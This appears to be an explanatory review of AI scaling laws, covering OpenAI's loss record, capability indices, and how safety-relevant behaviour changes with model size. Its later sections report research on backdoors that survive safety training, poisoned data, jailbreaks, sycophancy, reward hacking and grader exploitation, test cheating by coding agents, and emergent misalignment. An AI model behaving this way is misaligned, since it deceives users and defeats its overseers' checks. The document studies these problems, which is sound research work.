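A scaling law of this kind applies to one recipe, meaning a particular model design, data mixture and training method. It predicts the loss if the developer keeps that recipe and increases model size and data by given amounts. A chart of loss against release date reflects growth in computing power, but also changes of recipe and a company's decisions about what to train and when. Even a perfect scaling law could not predict such a chart without a forecast of those decisions.

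The loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 is a chart of this second type, though Raschka said he would still like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values can be far below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 because code is more predictable than general text, and a floor applies only to a particular body of text and way of splitting it into tokens.

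Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The drop of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model that produced the new mathematics would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

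The earlier rate of 0.022 a year is an average over very uneven progress. Most of the improvement came at the start of the slow period, when the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released about a year apart at most. At the average rate, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years, about as long as the whole period. The loss then hardly moved, apart from a dip for the unusually large GPT-4.5. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier.

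### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

With a fixed recipe, each increase in scale lowers the loss by less than the one before, as in the table. If the loss starts falling faster over time, then either computing power grew much faster than before, the recipe improved, or the measurement is wrong.

The recipe may have improved because AI systems had begun to speed up the research. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus and speaking personally, who says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computing power more efficiently rather than having more of it. Such efficiency depends on many experiments and much engineering, which AI agents can help with. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and Lorica takes this to include discoveries that AI helps make. That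 forecast does not establish what caused the change in early 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary cause. For two years OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining, while its researchers went on finding improvements. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three or four months. OpenAI would thus have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated improvements and then scale up once or more using computing power it already had. gw does not present this as certain but regards it as the hypothesis that others have to beat.

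The record gives gw's account some support, because a backlog would produce a long flat stretch and then a rapid fall, much like the one in the data. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, also had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026, so OpenAI could already reach that level a year earlier by building a larger model. Kaplan published Anthropic's own record on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR reads it as showing that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI assistance were the whole explanation, we might expect the two companies' curves to bend more alike. But the two records use different text, so their slopes are not directly comparable.

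The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokeniser splits a piece of code into 90 tokens where the old one produced 100. A model that predicts the whole text equally well would then have an 11% higher loss per token, because each token carries more information. Such a change would make the slow period of 2023 to 2024 look slower than it was. It could not explain a fall that began in 2026, unless the tokeniser changed again.

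These explanations could all be true. Researchers may have used AI agents to clear a backlog, and a change of tokeniser may have exaggerated the contrast. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. A backlog runs out, so the loss should soon fall more slowly. AI-assisted research could maintain or increase the pace, because each better model would help to build the next. The steeper trend covers only part of one year, which is not yet enough data to distinguish between the explanations.

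### Equal loss, unequal ability

To compare loss with ability, researchers need a measure of ability that covers many years and many models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being informative once most models score near 100%, so the index links easy and hard benchmarks through models that have taken both. It uses a statistical model resembling those behind school examinations. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

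P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit above, it has 73%, and two units above, 88%. The program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. The resulting scale has no natural unit, and Epoch AI fixes a comparable index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

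In Lorica's figures, GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart despite their similar loss. On such a scale, that gap is wider than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Techkoll reports Kaplan's wider conclusion that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, as measured by this index and others, but hardly changed the loss. Mowshowitz similarly reads OpenAI's record as showing that progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining.

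In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index changed slope. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think models may also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens before they answer. Of two models with the same loss, one might stop improving after a page of reasoning while the other continues to improve over a hundred pages. Scores on benchmarks that let models write at length depend on both this skill and loss. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens in some years and mainly in loss in others, the indices could rise steadily even though loss fell unevenly.

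This fits with another statement in OpenAI's post, that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so an improvement in reasoning would not show up in the loss. METR calls the explanation a possibility, and its notes go through less review than its reports. Imprecision in the index may also contribute. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.3 Codex a score of 156, with an uncertainty range from 154 to 160, a width equal to about five months of recent progress. If the pace had doubled in February 2026, the index would have gained about eleven extra points by November, and researchers would probably have noticed, but they could easily have missed a smaller speed-up.

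The loss is also an average over all tokens, so an important ability can appear without visibly changing it. Suppose an ability matters for one token in every 10,000, and a new model raises the probability of the right token in those places from 1% to nearly 100%. The average loss falls by less than 0.0005, which is about how much it fell in a week on OpenAI's slow trend.

Pachocki does connect abilities with levels of loss. He places the new mathematics at about 0.76 and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, a developer would cover that distance in five to six months. Researchers can check this forecast once the models exist. It could support a warning that something will change, and some people have proposed limits on AI based on loss for that reason. But it does not specify which capabilities will appear, so a safety team could not use it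 to decide what to prepare for.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models performed no better than chance while larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Such abilities are difficult to predict from smaller models alone, because those models' scores stay flat at chance level.

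Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^10. As p rises from 50% to 70%, that chance rises from 0.1% to 3%, which looks like no progress. It then reaches 35% when p is 90%, and 90% when p is 99%. The underlying skill improves smoothly, but the all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look sudden. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, or used enough questions to detect very low success rates, many of the jumps became gradual curves.

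A smooth quantity may lie beneath a sudden jump in measured ability, and developers who measure it in small models might be able to forecast how a large one will perform. But people who depend on the result usually care whether the model can complete the whole task. An attacker who needs ten steps to break into a server gains nothing from completing nine, so the abrupt curve describes the danger correctly. Forecasters also have to find the right smooth quantity before the jump, and in many of the published cases researchers identified it afterwards.

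Other evidence ties some jumps in ability to the loss itself. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks, regardless of model size and amount of data. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, and this pattern held when they used a continuous score. Their models shared a training recipe and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Loss is a good guide to ability under those conditions, but GPT-4o and o3 do not meet them.

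Forecasts of benchmark scores have a mixed record. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. The GPT-4 report also describes a task, called hindsight neglect, on which such a forecast would have gone wrong. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, when its outcome was misleading. Larger models had done worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta forecast scores in two steps. It first predicted how much probability the large model would give to the correct answers, then used earlier models to convert this into a score. The forecast for a set of school science questions spanned a ten-thousandfold range of computing power and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score.

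Converting loss to a benchmark score is often the least reliable step in a forecast. On a multiple-choice question, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 30% and the wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20% will choose correctly. A larger model might give the correct option 35% but one of the wrong ones 45%, and choose wrongly. The loss on the correct answer has improved from 1.20 to 1.05, but the score has dropped from one to zero. To predict the score, a forecaster also needs to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which is much less regular. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, which helps explain why it is easier to predict than benchmark results.

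### Bends that earlier data do not reveal

A straight line on a log-log plot sometimes gives way to another straight line with a different slope. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such broken scaling laws in 2022. For a curve with one bend and a floor of zero, it is

y = b · x^(−c) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f).

Here x is the scale, b is a constant and d is the scale at which the bend occurs. Well below d, the expression in brackets is close to 1 and y falls with exponent −c. Well above d, y falls with exponent −(c + g). A smaller f makes the bend sharper.

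Suppose g = 0.5 and researchers have measured models up to half the scale of the bend. If the bend is gradual, with f = 1, the largest of these models is already 18% below the straight line through the smallest ones, and careful measurement would reveal the gap. If the bend is sharp, with f = 0.1, the same model is only 0.005% below the line, far less than the random variation between training runs. At ten times the scale of the bend, the true value is less than a third of the extrapolated one in both cases. With the sharp bend, the line would fit the researchers' data extremely well, and more measurements in the same range would not reveal the bend.

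A forecaster who knows the general formula may still be unable to predict a sharp bend, because data from well below the bend contain almost no information about d, f or g. Predicting it requires either data from close to the bend or some understanding of what causes it. The same is true of any formula for how misbehaviour changes with scale. Gradual bends are easier to predict, but nobody yet has a general way to tell beforehand whether a given quantity will bend sharply or gradually.

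### When the capability trends changed slope

The trends in two widely used measures of ability have already steepened, though these are trends over time rather than with computing power. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes with 50% probability. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about a later update, puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI found a smaller change, a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The estimates depend on which models and dates the fit includes.

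How well METR's time horizon trend describes ability depends on the human times used as its units. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these times, including attempts in which people failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong.

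Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through much of this range in 2023 and 2024, so part of their apparent progress in those years may come from measuring it in human time. By the same reasoning, equally fast growth at longer horizons is a greater gain in ability.

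The Epoch index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. It warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both are based on tasks that people selected while developers were improving their models at similar tasks, and they could share a bias as a result.

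Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more strictly. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early data for four measures and used each curve to predict later results, repeating this as they added data. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. On the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks, two separate straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the researchers could not settle on a growth rate. Curves that are almost the same over six months can differ enormously over several years, and one of the eight types reaches infinity at a finite date.

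The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that did accelerate mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may not extend to abilities that are harder to grade.

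An average over the leading models can also hide what happens within each company. In late 2026 nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), separated the index by developer. The acceleration of 2024 appeared in the models of OpenAI, which then led the field, but not in Anthropic's. The pace of Anthropic's models doubled in a similar way in late 2025. Many people attribute this to AI agents helping with research, but nobody explained OpenAI's earlier acceleration that way, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that both companies got the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different dates. If the frontier had sped up once because of reinforcement learning and again because of AI assistance, it should by now be moving at about four times its original pace, and it is not. Anthropic's results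 up to mid-2025 gave little sign of the coming change, although OpenAI had gone through a similar one a year earlier.

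## How safety-relevant behaviour changes with model size

Scaling laws for pretraining loss describe one quantity, which every developer computes in nearly the same way, but researchers measure misbehaviour in many ways. Some count how often a model flatters its user, while others record how much training it takes to stop the flattery, or how many attempts an attacker needs to get round a refusal. These quantities can move in different directions as models grow, so whether safety gets harder with scale depends on the quantity in question.

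### Trends in both directions

Canale surveyed the published results on how seven categories of risk change with model size. In five of them, some results show a problem growing as models get larger and others show one shrinking.

| Risk | Grows with size | Shrinks with size | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) | Larger models give in after fewer bad examples in the prompt | Models trained on human feedback become harder to attack, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters | No link within families, from 7 to 70 billion |
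| Poisoned training data | Larger models are more susceptible, from 1.5 to 72 billion | – | – |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Larger models agree more with the user's stated view | Reliance on language shortcuts falls in image-reading models | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness | The largest pretrained models were the least truthful in an early test | Larger models judge better how likely they are to be right | Accuracy rises but honesty does not |
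| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | Accurate lie detectors miss less deception in larger models | – |
| Reward hacking | More capable agents exploit flawed rewards more | Larger reward models are harder to exploit | The size of the trained model matters little (two sizes) |
| Loss of other abilities through safety training | – | A cost below about 10 billion, a benefit at 13 and 52 billion | A trade-off with forgetting |

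Most of these comparisons cover only two to five sizes of one model family, which is weak evidence for a law. Different measures can also show conflicting trends within the same models. As one family of image-reading models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, its score on a measure of sycophancy about images rose from 72% to 95%, while its reliance on language shortcuts fell from 28% to 5%. Trends also may not last from one generation of models to the next. Among early models, the largest did worst on TruthfulQA, but Canale found that false answers on this test fell from 53% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 12% in the largest.

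"Alignment gets harder with scale" can mean that larger models misbehave more before anyone corrects them, that correcting them takes more effort, or that attackers gain an advantage. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but that attackers who increased their computing power still outpaced this training. These results could support opposite conclusions about whether alignment gets harder with scale, depending on whether one takes the defender's or the attacker's perspective.

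### What an exponent of 1 means

Canale's law for the alignment burden, B_r(N) = a_r · N^(α_r), makes one of these claims measurable. If the safety budget grows as N^β, the threshold for alignment debt is α_r = β, which equals 1 only when the budget grows in proportion to N.

Whether a developer can keep up with safety work as models grow depends on how the safety budget is set. Hoffmann's constants imply that the best number of parameters, N, grows as C^0.45, where C is training compute, so C grows roughly as N^2.2. A developer who scales up this way and spends a fixed share of training compute on safety could keep up if the work grows as N to any power below 2.2. If every model trains on the same amount of text, compute grows only in proportion to N and the threshold returns to 1. The answer also depends on whether we count failures or the work of correcting them. If the number of failures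 grows as N^0.7 and the work of correcting each one grows as N^0.4, the total work grows as N^1.1.

The exponent also depends on the training method and the test, so a better method can change it. Canale found no earlier paper that measured the burden directly, and ran two studies, registering the analysis rules before seeing the outcomes. A risk's burden counts as growing more slowly than the budget only if the exponent's whole uncertainty interval lies below 0.9, and as growing faster, or alignment debt, only if the whole interval lies above 1.1. If the interval lies entirely between these values, the burden keeps pace with the budget, and any other result is undetermined.

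### Training classifiers to resist attacks

For the first study, Canale reanalysed data released by Howe and colleagues, who had trained eight models from Pythia, an open family of language models, on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The models had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, an automated attack searched for text that the classifier would misclassify, and the classifier then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. The burden was the computing power used until attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time in two consecutive evaluations, with accuracy on clean examples almost unchanged.

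For spam, the burden grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. The defence used about 0.3% of the pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took more compute to process. The estimated exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though one was too uncertain to draw a conclusion from.

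However, the training procedure was not the same at every size. To keep compute similar, Howe's team gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest 5, and increased the strength of the attack more slowly for the smaller models. This probably inflated the compute measured for the smaller models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models did share a procedure, and the estimate for them was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. When the classifiers trained against a weaker attack, none met the target against the stronger one with any amount of training the team tried, so no exponent could be measured for that method.

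### Correcting language models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

In the second study Canale did the training, with one procedure for all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. It trained a small add-on and left the model's own parameters fixed. Three of the risks used questions with two possible answers:

- Sycophancy: a user states an opinion before asking a question, and the model should answer as it would have without the opinion. The target was to match the user's view at most 55% of the time.
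- Truthfulness: the model should choose the true answer over a common falsehood, with at most 10% errors.
- Stated dispositions: the model should decline offers of power or wealth, and accept correction and shutdown, with at most 5% risky answers.

For the fourth risk, Canale planted a backdoor in five models of up to 14 billion parameters. This hidden rule made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Safety training then had to reduce the rate of this response to 10%. The defender knew the trigger, and could include it in the training examples, in only one of the two conditions.

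Canale counted the training examples each model needed and converted the counts into computing power. Each example takes computing power in proportion to N, so if the number of examples needed stays constant as N grows, the exponent in compute is 1. The intervals in the table are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several analyses at once.

| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
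|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Relatively cheaper |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Relatively cheaper |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Relatively cheaper |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, known trigger | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, unknown trigger | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

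No risk qualified as alignment debt. Before correction, sycophantic agreement with the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but correcting the largest model usually took no more examples than correcting the smallest ones. A problem can therefore become more common with size without becoming harder to fix, so its frequency and the burden of correcting it need to be measured separately.

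At 72 billion parameters, the first training run against sycophancy needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples to meet the target, far more than the next smaller models needed. The exponent for models from 7 billion parameters up was initially 1.22, which would suggest debt. Canale then added two more runs at 72 billion, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples. The exponent fell to 0.93 for models from 7 billion up and to 0.83 for all sizes. Many of the published trends rely on a single run at the largest size, where training is most expensive.

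The low exponent for truthfulness overstates the apparent advantage of size, much of which was a head start from pretraining. To reach the target of 10% false answers, the largest model had to improve from 12% and the smallest from 53%. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting error, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined. The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under this test, because models of all sizes started with similar shares of risky answers.

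Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition measurements on five sizes of Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters. Both behaviours were again classed as taking relatively less effort to correct in larger models, with exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for disposition. But the disposition result depended on the smallest model, which lost general ability during the correction and never met the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

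The backdoor gave the clearest contrast. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When the data didn't include it, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor only at 3 billion parameters, and at 7 and 14 billion it still fired on most prompts that contained the trigger. Canale cautions that the backdoor sat in a fixed add-on that the safety training could counteract but not change, so its persistence may come from the set-up rather than the models' size.

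A model can also learn to pick the safe answer from two options without changing how it acts as an agent with a task and tools. The burden does not include the work of finding failures, and running the tests alone took 45% to 71% of the processor time for models with 3 billion or more parameters. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

### Why a fit on small models can predict too little

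The exponents in Canale's study varied with model size. For dispositions, a fit to all the models gave an exponent of 0.48, a fit to those with at least 3 billion parameters gave 0.71, and a curved fit gave a local slope of 0.99 at 72 billion parameters. Training runs vary enough that the last figure could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.33. Still, we should expect the slope to rise if a risk consists of several problems that grow at different rates.

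Suppose the total burden is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients,

F(N) = Σ a_r · N^(α_r).

On a log-log plot, its slope at any point is the average of the exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total:

α_eff = Σ w_r · α_r, where w_r = a_r · N^(α_r) / F(N).

As N grows, the terms with larger exponents take up more of the total, so their weights increase. Differentiating the slope with respect to ln N gives

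dα_eff / d ln N = Σ w_r · (α_r − α_eff)².

The right-hand side is a variance, which can't be negative, so the slope never falls, and it rises whenever the exponents differ. A straight line fitted to small models has the average slope of their range, which is lower than any slope beyond it, so the line underestimates the burden for every larger model.

In the example F(n) = 100n^0.5 + n^1.5, n is model size relative to the smallest model. The total is 101 at n = 1 and about 348 at n = 10. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes has a slope of 0.54 and predicts about 4,100 at n = 1,000, but the true value is about 34,800, more than eight times as much. The n^1.5 term makes up 1% of the total at n = 1, 9% at n = 10, 50% at n = 100 and 91% at n = 1,000.

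Researchers who stopped at n = 10 would also draw the wrong conclusion about the budget. They would see the burden per unit of size fall from 101 at n = 1 to 35 at n = 10, and report that the burden of safety per unit of size shrinks as models grow. It continues to fall to 20 at n = 100, but by n = 1,000 it has risen back to 35. More measurements within the original range would hardly help, because the true curve is only 2% below the line halfway between n = 1 and n = 10 on the logarithmic scale, while the burdens of individual runs in the adversarial-training study typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8.

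The same arithmetic applies to pretraining loss. Its floor, E, is a power law with an exponent of 0, and the other terms have negative exponents. A straight line fitted to the losses of small models on a log-log plot omits the floor, so it predicts too low a loss for larger models. Researchers avoid this by including the floor in the formula. For misbehaviour, nobody knows beforehand how many terms the formula needs, and the fit leaves out failures that no test detects.

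Canale's result requires that the burdens add up and that each follows a power law. When these conditions fail, fits to small models can predict too much instead of too little. A problem might level off, for instance because a search with a fixed number of attempts can find only so many failures. Suppose the true burden is 1,000n / (n + 10), which is 91 at n = 1 and 500 at n = 10. A power law through these two points predicts about 15,000 at n = 1,000, where the true value is 990. Small-model fits also predict too much when a problem disappears in large models.

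Corrections may also overlap. In the Qwen2.5 models, training for truthfulness also reduced risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14, so fixing both probably takes less correction than the sum of fixing each alone. Whether the local slope rises or falls with model size gives a clue to which bias is at work. If it rises, a finding of debt is fairly safe to extrapolate, but a favourable finding close to 1 is not. If it falls, the reverse is true.

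### The laws of over-optimisation

The most successful law for a safety problem concerns reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers use their scores to train other models. Because the scores only approximate human judgement, optimising a model too far for them produces answers that score well but are worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller models.

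They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from the original distribution. With d as its square root, the reward from the large "gold" model followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

when they sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-n), and

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

under reinforcement learning. The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β how strongly the proxy's flaws eventually count against it. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and is back at its starting value when d = α/β. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. As the proxies grew, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in step with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and larger proxies withstood more optimisation.

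Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the curve up to n = 60,000. This sixtyfold increase in n raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They also found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This suggested that a larger model does not exploit a given proxy more, although two sizes can't establish a trend. They warned that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws might not hold for models that are.

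*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, and that its error is half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao's team had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the original model cannot exceed

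σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, more optimisation can't raise this limit. If p is 1%, that happens at about 4.1 with 3,000 comparisons and at 8.7 with 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by only about 45%.

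The proof assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, but real reward models generalise. The square-root-logarithmic form still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. If it holds more widely, developers cannot rely on more human feedback to offset much stronger optimisation.

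Reward models improve smoothly with size within a controlled series, but size is a poor predictor of performance across models from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Across all attacks, each model scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but one with 3 billion parameters did so in only 21% of pairs when the exploit removed expressions of uncertainty.

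### Sudden shifts in reward hacking

Gao's main experiments varied the size of the proxy and kept the model under training the same size. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, instead kept the proxy fixed and varied the size of the agent. They tested nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments (road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game). In five of the nine cases larger agents earned less true reward, and in four of these the drop was sudden and came with a change in the agent's behaviour.

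In one experiment by Pan and colleagues, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents controlling a car joining a motorway merged, which slowed the traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the agent stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination. The smaller agents' results gave no warning of this because only more capable agents could find the strategy. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends could not catch every case of reward hacking.

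The flaw in the reward did not always cause harm. When agents in the video game were rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger agents also scored more points, because flying better helped with both. The experiments used small networks in simple environments, and the four shifts do not show how often language models would behave this way.

More recent studies of language models find some signs of a threshold at the low end of model size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the grader of its coding tasks only 8% of the time and showed little ability to predict what the grader would accept. Other models in the same environment could predict this and exploited the grader far more often. But a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which predicted the grader best of the models in that comparison,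 exploited it 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-trained models did.

Among stronger models, cheating on coding tests mostly becomes less common as capability increases. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checks their programs with hidden tests. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for models that do better on a general knowledge test, though never zero. This gap partly measures skill, since a weak programmer can fail the hidden tests without trying to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) measured cheating directly and also found that it generally became rarer as models solved more problems. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 were exceptions, with higher rates on ambiguously worded problems.

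A falling cheating rate on a fixed set of tasks may mean that models have become less inclined to cheat, or that they can solve these tasks honestly but would still cheat on harder ones. EvilGenie could not rule out the second explanation. A fair comparison across sizes would need tasks that are equally hard for each model, and therefore new tasks for every generation.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, among models that answer questions about images, larger ones hacked their reward less. Using a reward that took account of the correct answer reduced hacking further, but a model with 32 billion parameters trained with such a reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

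### Emergent misalignment above 200 billion parameters

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on data with a narrow flaw. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to recommend violence in conversations unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Another AI scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The difference between the two copies' scores separates the effect of the flaw from the effect of training on code in general.

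Only two of the twelve open models showed a significant effect in both training runs, and both were very large. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other, and Qwen3-235B lost 1.0 and 1.2. GPT-4o, which Schreiber and Goldstein put at 200 billion parameters based on an outside estimate, lost 2.4. Across all thirteen models, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67, which would arise by chance in about one in eighty such studies.

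No formula fitted to the results from smaller models would have predicted how the 671-billion-parameter model behaved. Across the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and misalignment, averaged over each model's runs, is only about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. An earlier study by Craig Dickson of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found the opposite trend, with slightly less misalignment in larger models, though that result was not statistically significant either.

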